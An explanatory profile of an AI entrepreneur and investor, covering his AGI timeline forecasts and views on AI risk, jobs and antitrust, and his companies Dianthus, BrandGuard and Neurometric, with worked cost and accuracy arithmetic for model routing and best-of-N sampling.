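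He was warier of agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. According to F4 Fund's summary of a May 2025 essay, he advised avoiding most agent companies until there were more uses that didn't need 99.9% accuracy. HalfCourt had invested in one, WayFound, which makes software to supervise other companies' agents. After Talla, May had good reason to be careful about accuracy, and small errors do add up over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only 82% of the time, compared with 98% for an agent that is 99.9% accurate. But this calculation assumes that the agent never notices its mistakes. An agent that can test its work and try again, as is often possible in programming, can succeed with a much higher error rate.

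### General AI and its dangers

In 2016 May guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, was 20 to 25 years away. He told Reese that extending past progress in a straight line would give 100 to 200 years, but that progress was accelerating. He expected an AI to write a great novel well before AGI. He thought one of the last abilities AI would gain was drawing analogies between distant fields, such as using the behaviour of ant colonies to explain human society.

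By early 2025 he was telling Jacobs that AI was both overhyped and underhyped. He disagreed equally with people who thought AGI was around the corner and everyone would soon be out of work, and with those who called AI fancy statistics. This was consistent with his 2016 forecast, which pointed to 2036–2041. He later told Hiner that AI could automate perhaps 4–6% of human work and might reach 80% in 10 to 15 years, which gives about the same dates.

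May gave up his belief in the singularity, the idea that the first machine to match human intelligence will improve itself so fast that nobody can catch up. In his undated essay *AI Investor Reveals*, he explains why he doesn't invest in companies that aim to build AGI. He argues that the leading groups are so close together that the others would soon copy the winner. He also argues that a machine with human-level intelligence wouldn't necessarily be good at improving itself, since humans don't know exactly how to build AGI either. He expects the money to go to companies that find uses for AGI.

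*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025) presents the opposite view. It is an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose scenario had AI taking over AI research by about 2027. On this view, an AI that can do a competent researcher's job needs no special talent for self-improvement, because a company can run thousands of copies of it day and night. That is a strong reply to May's second argument. His first may well be right, but it concerns who gets rich. If five companies build AGI within months of each other, an investor in one of them might do badly even though everyone's life changes.

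People who study the question full-time also disagree about when extremely capable AI systems will arrive. In a discussion published by the research group Epoch AI, one participant called himself more conservative than Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expected such systems in 2026 or 2027.

The business professor Ethan Mollick has asked how anyone who thinks AGI is close can justify backing a startup that needs five to ten years to pay off. Founder Collective's *If AGI Is Coming, Why Invest in Anything?* argues that society would need a decade or so to absorb even today's models. May similarly told Jacobs that people can't learn a new tool every day, even if each is better than the last.

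May told Reese in 2016 that he was "no more afraid than not afraid" of AGI. Nobody knew how to give a machine motives, so he saw no more reason to expect bad ones than good ones. People who worry about AI see that same ignorance as the problem, because a good outcome depends on luck if nobody can choose a powerful system's goals.

May worried about who would get AGI first. At the time, OpenAI planned to share its research widely, and he feared that this would let some malicious person add the last missing piece and keep the resulting AGI for themselves. He compared it to opening up nuclear weapons research, and said he would rather Larry Page, Mark Zuckerberg or Jeff Bezos made the decisions, because running large companies had forced them to think about law and ethics. But the heads of large companies also answer to shareholders, and outsiders can't check research they never see. May's later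 essay weakens his case further, because if competitors can quickly copy the first AGI, keeping it inside Google or Amazon wouldn't keep it from others for long.

He was also torn about regulation. He feared that countries such as North Korea would misuse AI, but thought heavy American rules would push the work overseas. He said that most politicians were lawyers who didn't understand the technology, and that most technologists had no training in ethics or politics.

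### Ethics, jobs and judgment

May returned to that lack of training in his 2022 interview with Turchin. Civil engineering students usually have to take an ethics course, because people can die if someone skimps on a bridge's concrete, but as far as he knew, most electrical engineering and computer science students didn't have to. He wanted large technology companies to teach their staff how to reason about ethical choices, in addition to the usual training on data and bias.

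His example was a navigation app that knows when everyone has to be at work. It could give each driver the fastest route, or send a driver who is running early on a slower road so that a late one arrives on time. It could also save the best routes for the drivers worth most to advertisers. A course might help a programmer see the problem. But civil engineers must also follow building codes and can lose their licences, and these rules probably do more than courses to keep bridges standing. A junior programmer is also unlikely to decide how much weight the app gives advertisers.

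PeopleReign's (2022) notes for the same interview list as a topic why people who fear a robot takeover are modern Luddites, after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The transcript shows that Turchin, not May, made the comparison, and that it was mainly about jobs. May replied that he wasn't worried in the near term, but that machines would probably outdo humans at everything someday.

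May expected new jobs to replace old ones, partly because people pay for status. Horse riding was once common and is now an expensive hobby, and handmade suits have also become a luxury. The horse example is awkward, though, because the hobby needs far fewer horses than transport did. May also stressed retraining, and he had invested in AdeptID, which uses models to look for less obvious matches between jobs. For example, a good pharmacy cashier might make a good flight attendant, since both jobs depend on being pleasant to the public.

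By 2025 May was advising that judgment would become more valuable. He took the argument from *Prediction Machines*, a book on the economics of AI. When milk gets cheaper, people buy more of it and want more cookies, so the price of cookies may rise. Similarly, AI lowers the cost of predictions and routine work, and people need judgment to decide what to do with them. For example, people can't rely on AI to determine whether a lower risk of heart disease is worth a higher risk of cancer.

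Jacobs pointed out that the skills May expected to gain value were, conveniently, those of a chief executive and investor. A study May himself gave as an example raises a more serious problem. Radiologists who could overrule an algorithm ignored it when they felt sure of themselves and followed it when they were unsure and its confidence was low. By May's account, they would have done better to follow it whenever its confidence was high and rely on themselves otherwise. So the experts had judgment but used it at the wrong times. May's argument also works only while AI remains worse at judgment than people, because an AI that caught up would compete with experienced managers too.

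May also argued that if AI does the work of junior bankers and consultants, nobody will get the practice needed to become a senior one. He suggested long apprenticeships, or leaving about a fifth of the work to humans.

### Breaking up the largest buyers

May described his view of competition policy as very contrarian for someone in technology. He thought startup sales were scarce because only a handful of companies can afford large purchases, while many investors blamed the Biden administration's competition regulators. Six startups may compete in one market, and once Google or Apple has bought one, the other five have few potential buyers left. If the government split Meta or Amazon into three or four companies, each would still be worth a couple of hundred billion dollars, and they would have to compete with one another for acquisitions.

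This would work only if the new companies wanted the same startups. If Amazon were split into a cloud business and a shop, the two might have little reason to bid against each other. May's own evidence also suggests a different cause. The head of acquisitions at one of America's 200 largest companies had told him that the company wanted to buy startups, but venture capitalists who had invested at very high valuations refused to sell for less. More buyers might raise offers somewhat, but a startup whose last valuation was far too high would still be overpriced.

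### Copying a software product

May also told Jacobs that AI would eventually copy much of what a software product does, but probably not for another eight years, or until about 2033. Products would then no longer be protected by the years it took to write them. He expected businesses that sell only software to struggle, and preferred those with physical equipment, strong brands or regulatory barriers.

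Eighteen months later, Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) described how one engineer, supervising Anthropic's Claude, moved Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, had about 535,000 lines of Zig code.

That was easier than the task May had in mind, because Sumner had Bun's source code, which showed everything the new version should do. A company copying a competitor's product sees only the screens and the documentation, and has to work out the rest. May said he could ask an AI for a payroll system, for example, but he didn't know all the state tax rules it would have to follow. A copy of Zapier would also need other companies' permission to connect to their services.

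Even so, the products May was talking about were protected mainly by the time it took to write them, and writing half a million lines in 11 days removes most of that protection. His forecast on this point was much too slow. Investors were already nervous about software companies by then. Fortune's *AI agents* reported in May 2026 that hedge funds were selling software shares and buying chipmakers, according to Goldman Sachs. Those sales reflect investors' fears and would have happened whether or not any company had yet lost customers to a copy.

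## Later companies: Dianthus, BrandGuard and Neurometric (2021–2026)

May left PJC to build Dianthus, which bought small online retailers and planned to run them with AI. It launched in mid-2021 with May as chief technology officer and Chris Litster as chief executive. Litster had run Buildium, a property-management software company, and sold it for $580 million.

Many companies were buying online shops at the time, mostly sellers on Amazon. Dianthus wanted shops with their own websites, often built on Shopify, because they know far more about their customers than Amazon sellers do. Underscore VC's *Why we invested Dianthus* explained that Dianthus would pool the shops' customer data, use it to predict what people would buy and write marketing for different groups of customers, and later automate much of the shops' routine work. Owning the shops, rather than selling them this software, meant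 Dianthus would keep all the extra profit, but it also had to find the money to buy them and bear the losses if sales fell.

Dianthus announced an $11.5 million seed round in March 2022, led by PJC, Underscore and Calacanis, the early Backupify supporter. It also borrowed money. In February it had announced its first major purchase, Cuddle Clones, which makes stuffed toys modelled on people's pets. Built In's *AI-Backed Dianthus Pulls in $11.5M to Acquire D2C E-Commerce Brands* reported revenue of $16 million for 2021 and plans to buy seven to ten more businesses in 2022.

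The timing was terrible. Companies that bought online shops had raised more than $16 billion while interest rates were low and the pandemic pushed people to shop online, but many began to struggle in 2022, according to PYMNTS's *OpenStore Shifts Focus From Shopify Aggregator to Menswear Brand*. Thrasio, one of the largest, had raised about $3 billion and filed for bankruptcy in early 2024, according to GeekWire's *Cap Hill Brands, which buys e-commerce companies, merges with product developer Juvo*.

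May left Dianthus in 2022. Loopio, a software company whose board Litster later joined, says Litster's time at Dianthus ended in 2023. In September 2023, the Kentucky Secretary of State's *Annual Report* (2023) for Cuddle Clones' holding company listed an Ohio firm, CC Brand Holdings, as its manager. So Dianthus had probably parted with Cuddle Clones, its first big purchase, within about 18 months of buying it. There seems to be no public account of how Dianthus ended or what its investors got back.

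### BrandGuard

May's next company, Nova, said it had started in 2022 with software that generated advertising campaigns for large companies (Nova, 2023). Marketing chiefs loved the idea but worried that the AI would produce ads that didn't suit their brands, so Nova built BrandGuard to check the ads and released a test version in May 2023. BrandGuard soon became the main business. By April 2024 the company was calling itself BrandGuard, though its legal name was still Nova AI, Inc.

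BrandGuard built dozens of AI models from the brand guidelines and sample content a customer supplied. The models scored each new piece of content before publication, whether a person or a machine had made it (Argon Ventures' *BrandGuard* describes both uses). One model might check the tone of an ad and another the colours of the logo. A chatbot called BrandGPT answered questions about the guidelines and explained why an ad broke them.

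Avocado Digital, an early customer, is an agency that advertises health care and spirits. Both industries are heavily regulated, so a bad ad can have consequences much worse than embarrassment. The agency's chief executive said it chose Nova largely because of BrandGuard. But general chatbots were getting better at reading a style guide and comparing an ad with it, which may have made a separate checker harder to sell. In April 2024, BrandGuard began giving away its core tools, including the scoring system and BrandGPT (BrandGuard, 2024).

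Sightly, a marketing technology company, announced on 4 April 2025 that it had bought Nova AI's assets, including BrandGuard (Sightly, 2025). May told Hiner that the sale took place in autumn 2024, so the two companies probably agreed the deal then and announced it months later. Sightly took the technology and hired some of the engineers and data scientists, and May became an adviser.

Neither side published a price. May called it a "so so exit", so it is probably one of the two mediocre exits he mentioned to Jacobs.

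### From chips to "thinking algorithms"

Neurometric grew out of May's evaluation of Cerebras, an AI chip designer that had filed to go public. A firm that manages a wealthy family's money asked him to evaluate the company in autumn 2024, and he started studying the new chips for inference, which means running a trained AI model to get an answer. He expected companies to use several kinds of chip alongside Nvidia's graphics processors, and thought they would need software to manage the mix.

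May brought in Byron Galbraith, who had worked with him at Talla, where they had run short of computing power. Galbraith had about a decade's experience with CUDA, the software programmers use to run models on Nvidia's chips. Galbraith kept asking why inference would grow enough for anyone to need all this new hardware, and May kept replying that models were starting to do more computation for each answer. After about the third exchange, May wondered whether they should be working on that instead.

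They had two more co-founders. Dave Rauchwerk (the podcast's transcript spells it "Rochework") is a hardware specialist whose earlier company made a $9 computer. Calvin Cooper, a friend who had helped May think through the idea, runs the business side.

May told Hiner that he would have preferred not to start another company. His rule was to do so only for something that could become enormous, and he thought inference could. He put the world's software market at around $600 billion and the American labour market alone at $9–10 trillion. If AI does work that companies now pay people to do, companies can pay for it from the much larger sum.

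Neurometric raised a $4 million pre-seed round in spring 2026 and announced it, along with its product, on 25 June (Neurometric, 2026). The investors included Betaworks, ex/ante and Everywhere Ventures, according to AlleyWatch's *Neurometric Raises $4M to Build the Infrastructure Layer That Matches Every AI* (2026). Calacanis and Dharmesh Shah, who had both backed Backupify sixteen years earlier, also invested.

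### Why companies overpay for inference

AI suppliers usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. A program that does a job in many steps can make dozens of paid calls to a model. Companies tend to send every call to a frontier model, one of the most capable general models available, because that is the fastest way to get a product working. They tend not to check later whether each step needs one.

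May said one publicly traded company told him its bills were more than $10 million a month. *Tokenmaxxing is out, tokenminning is in*, Neurometric's summary of a June 2026 New York Times article, cites Uber, which used up a year's AI budget in four months.

Many of the calls are for simple tasks, such as deciding whether a customer sounds angry. A small language model can often handle these. It has far fewer parameters, the numbers a model learns during training, so it needs less computation for each token. By May's figures, a large model might take 800 milliseconds to begin its answer, and a small one a fifth or a tenth of that. A small model can also run on older, cheaper chips.

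May likes to compare a frontier model to the scientist Stephen Wolfram, who is brilliant on any subject but whom nobody would hire to do their accounts. The comparison illustrates the cost argument well but slightly overstates what small models can do. An accountant knows more about accounting than Wolfram does, but a small model has no such advantage over a frontier model until someone trains it for the job.

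Most of the large companies Neurometric spoke to had not got far with AI, but the few that had were already moving their simple, high-volume tasks to small models. Each had worked this out independently. Neurometric sells a way to do it without a team of specialists.

### Choosing a model for each task

A company that uses AI to handle support emails might have a model judge each customer's mood, pick out the product's name, write a summary and draft a reply. Neurometric's software records these calls to the model and sorts them into the four tasks. It then tests different models on examples of each task and grades the answers. Neurometric's general-purpose rankings would be a poor substitute for these tests, because a model that does well on exam questions may be bad at finding product names.

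After the tests, a program called a router sends each new call to the cheapest model that meets the customer's requirements for accuracy and speed. The first three tasks might go to small models and the replies to a frontier model. The software repeats the tests as prices change and new models come out.

If a small model's answer seems uncertain, the software can pass the call to a stronger model. This costs little if it happens rarely. Neurometric's *What Does A Token Engineering Platform Do?* puts the cost of a specialised small model at as little as a fiftieth of a frontier model's. At that price, trying the small model first on 100 calls costs as much as two frontier calls. If ten of those calls then go to the frontier model, the total is the cost of 12 frontier calls, which is 88% less than sending it all 100. If 40 do, the saving drops to 58%.

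The weak point is the small model's assessment of its own answers. If it assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, the query never reaches the stronger model, and the customer may not notice the mistake.

When no existing model is both good and cheap enough, the software trains one. A common method, called distillation, trains a small model to reproduce a large model's answers to many examples of the task. Neurometric also offers a marketplace of small models it has already trained for common tasks.

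The software also stores answers and reuses them when the same question comes up again, which avoids the cost of another call. It can do this for questions that are merely similar, but that is riskier. A shop may well give opposite answers to "Can I return an opened box?" and "Can I return an unopened box?", even though the wording is nearly identical.

Neurometric originally planned to give customers a dashboard with controls for all this. May called that a mistake because very few people wanted the controls and most companies wanted someone to handle it for them. In December 2025 he expected the software to start making changes by itself in late spring or early summer, and the June launch was about on time.

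### Trying more than once

A small model can also improve its answers by doing more computation on each question, using methods May calls "thinking algorithms". In chain of thought, for example, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

Best-of-N is the easiest to analyse. The model answers the same question N times, and a checker picks the best answer. Suppose each try has a 60% chance of being right, the tries are independent, and the checker always spots a right answer. With three tries, the method fails only if all three are wrong, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so it succeeds 93.6% of the time.

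Real gains are smaller, because a model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model has a 90% chance of answering each easy one correctly and a 30% chance with each hard one. It still averages 60% on a single try. Three tries raise its score to 99.9% on the easy questions but only 65.7% on the hard ones, for an average of 82.8%. Even a hundred tries won't help if the answer depends on a fact the model hasn't learned.

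The checker matters just as much, because the success rate would fall back to 60% if it chose at random. A program can check code by running tests, but there is no equally reliable test for a polite reply to an angry customer.

Three tries also cost three times as much as one, plus the cost of checking. That is a serious expense with a frontier model, but with a small model at a fiftieth of the price, three tries cost only 6% as much as a single frontier call, so repeated tries work well with small models.

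In late 2025 Neurometric published a leaderboard of models combined with different thinking algorithms and tested on CRMArena, a set of customer-management tasks. The best model overall was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose parameters are free to download, followed by the Chinese models DeepSeek R1 and Qwen. But gpt-oss-120b did terribly on some tasks, and smaller models did certain tasks more efficiently. May concluded that a company should typically use three to five models.

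He said openly that the leaderboard was also meant to attract customers before there was a product. It covered only models on Amazon's Bedrock service, which did not then offer GPT-5 or Google's Gemini, so an open model's first place is weak evidence of how it compares with the best closed ones. The finding that different models suit different tasks is more useful, and it doesn't depend on which model came first.

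### Neurometric's results so far

In Neurometric's best-known result, a customer's bill for one process fell from $40,000 a year to $250 a month, or $3,000 a year, while accuracy rose from 70% to 96%.

This is one customer, and companies tend to publicise their best cases. The improvement in accuracy is also slightly doubtful as evidence for small models. If the customer was getting 70% from a frontier model, its instructions to the model may have been poor. Better instructions and proper testing might have fixed many of the errors without a change of model, though they would not have lowered the cost.

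Neurometric also reports 72.7% accuracy on customer-management tasks, against a baseline of 58%. That is about a third fewer errors, but more than one task in four is still wrong.

The company says its customers typically cut their inference charges by 80%. Even if every replacement model cost a fiftieth as much, a customer would have to shift about 82% of its current spending to those models to save that much. This is plausible for a customer that sends everything to a frontier model, but much less so for one that mostly uses AI for difficult work.

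Customers' savings also limit what Neurometric can charge. The customer in its example saves $37,000 a year and would probably pay only a fraction of that. May acknowledged that a business with $100 million in revenue and a $20,000 AI bill has little reason to bother. The company spending $10 million a month is a much better prospect, since a 2% cut would save it $200,000 a month. May thought Neurometric could probably cut that company's bill by half.

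However, large companies can build their own systems. In issue 2 of *Tokenminning*, his newsletter on using tokens efficiently, May described how Coinbase sends its calls through its own gateway to dozens of models. Neurometric argues that few firms can build and maintain every part of such a system, but that may change as AI takes over the specialist work. In June 2026 Neurometric's podcast, *Token Engineering*, discussed a paper from Fastino Labs in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet built and improved small models from start to finish. Neurometric's competitors could also use a general model for this work.

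### The 75% forecast

May has forecast that 75% of inference will run on open and small models. In December 2025 he gave Hiner a bolder guess, that the most advanced models would handle only 10–15% of AI work in seven years. He put their current share at 90–95%, but admitted that he had seen no data and was making the number up.

May has a financial interest in being right, since his company makes money by switching customers to smaller models. Some evidence from people who don't share that interest supports him. ScienceBlog's *Small AI Models Match Giants With SIFT Algorithm* (2025) reported that researchers at ETH Zurich had got small models to match ones 40 times their size. Their method, SIFT, picks out useful examples for each question and briefly trains the model on them before it answers. This extra training takes computation, so a model 40 times smaller isn't 40 times cheaper to use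 this way. AT&T's experience is closer to what May has in mind. According to Neurometric's summary of the Times article, it showed that companies can save up to 90% by using less powerful models for most tasks.

Lower prices won't necessarily reduce total spending on AI, because companies find more uses for it as it gets cheaper. May expects this, and it would benefit Neurometric, which needs customers that spend heavily on AI.

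The forecast is also easier to meet than it sounds, because open models can be large. The top model on Neurometric's own leaderboard was open but had about 120 billion parameters. Companies could fulfil May's prediction by switching to large open models, without training any small ones.

Whether the forecast comes true also depends on whether he is counting calls or money. Suppose 75% of calls go to models that cost a fiftieth as much as a frontier model, and all calls are the same length. The 25% that go to frontier models would still account for about 94% of spending on inference, although the total would be much smaller than if frontier models handled every call.
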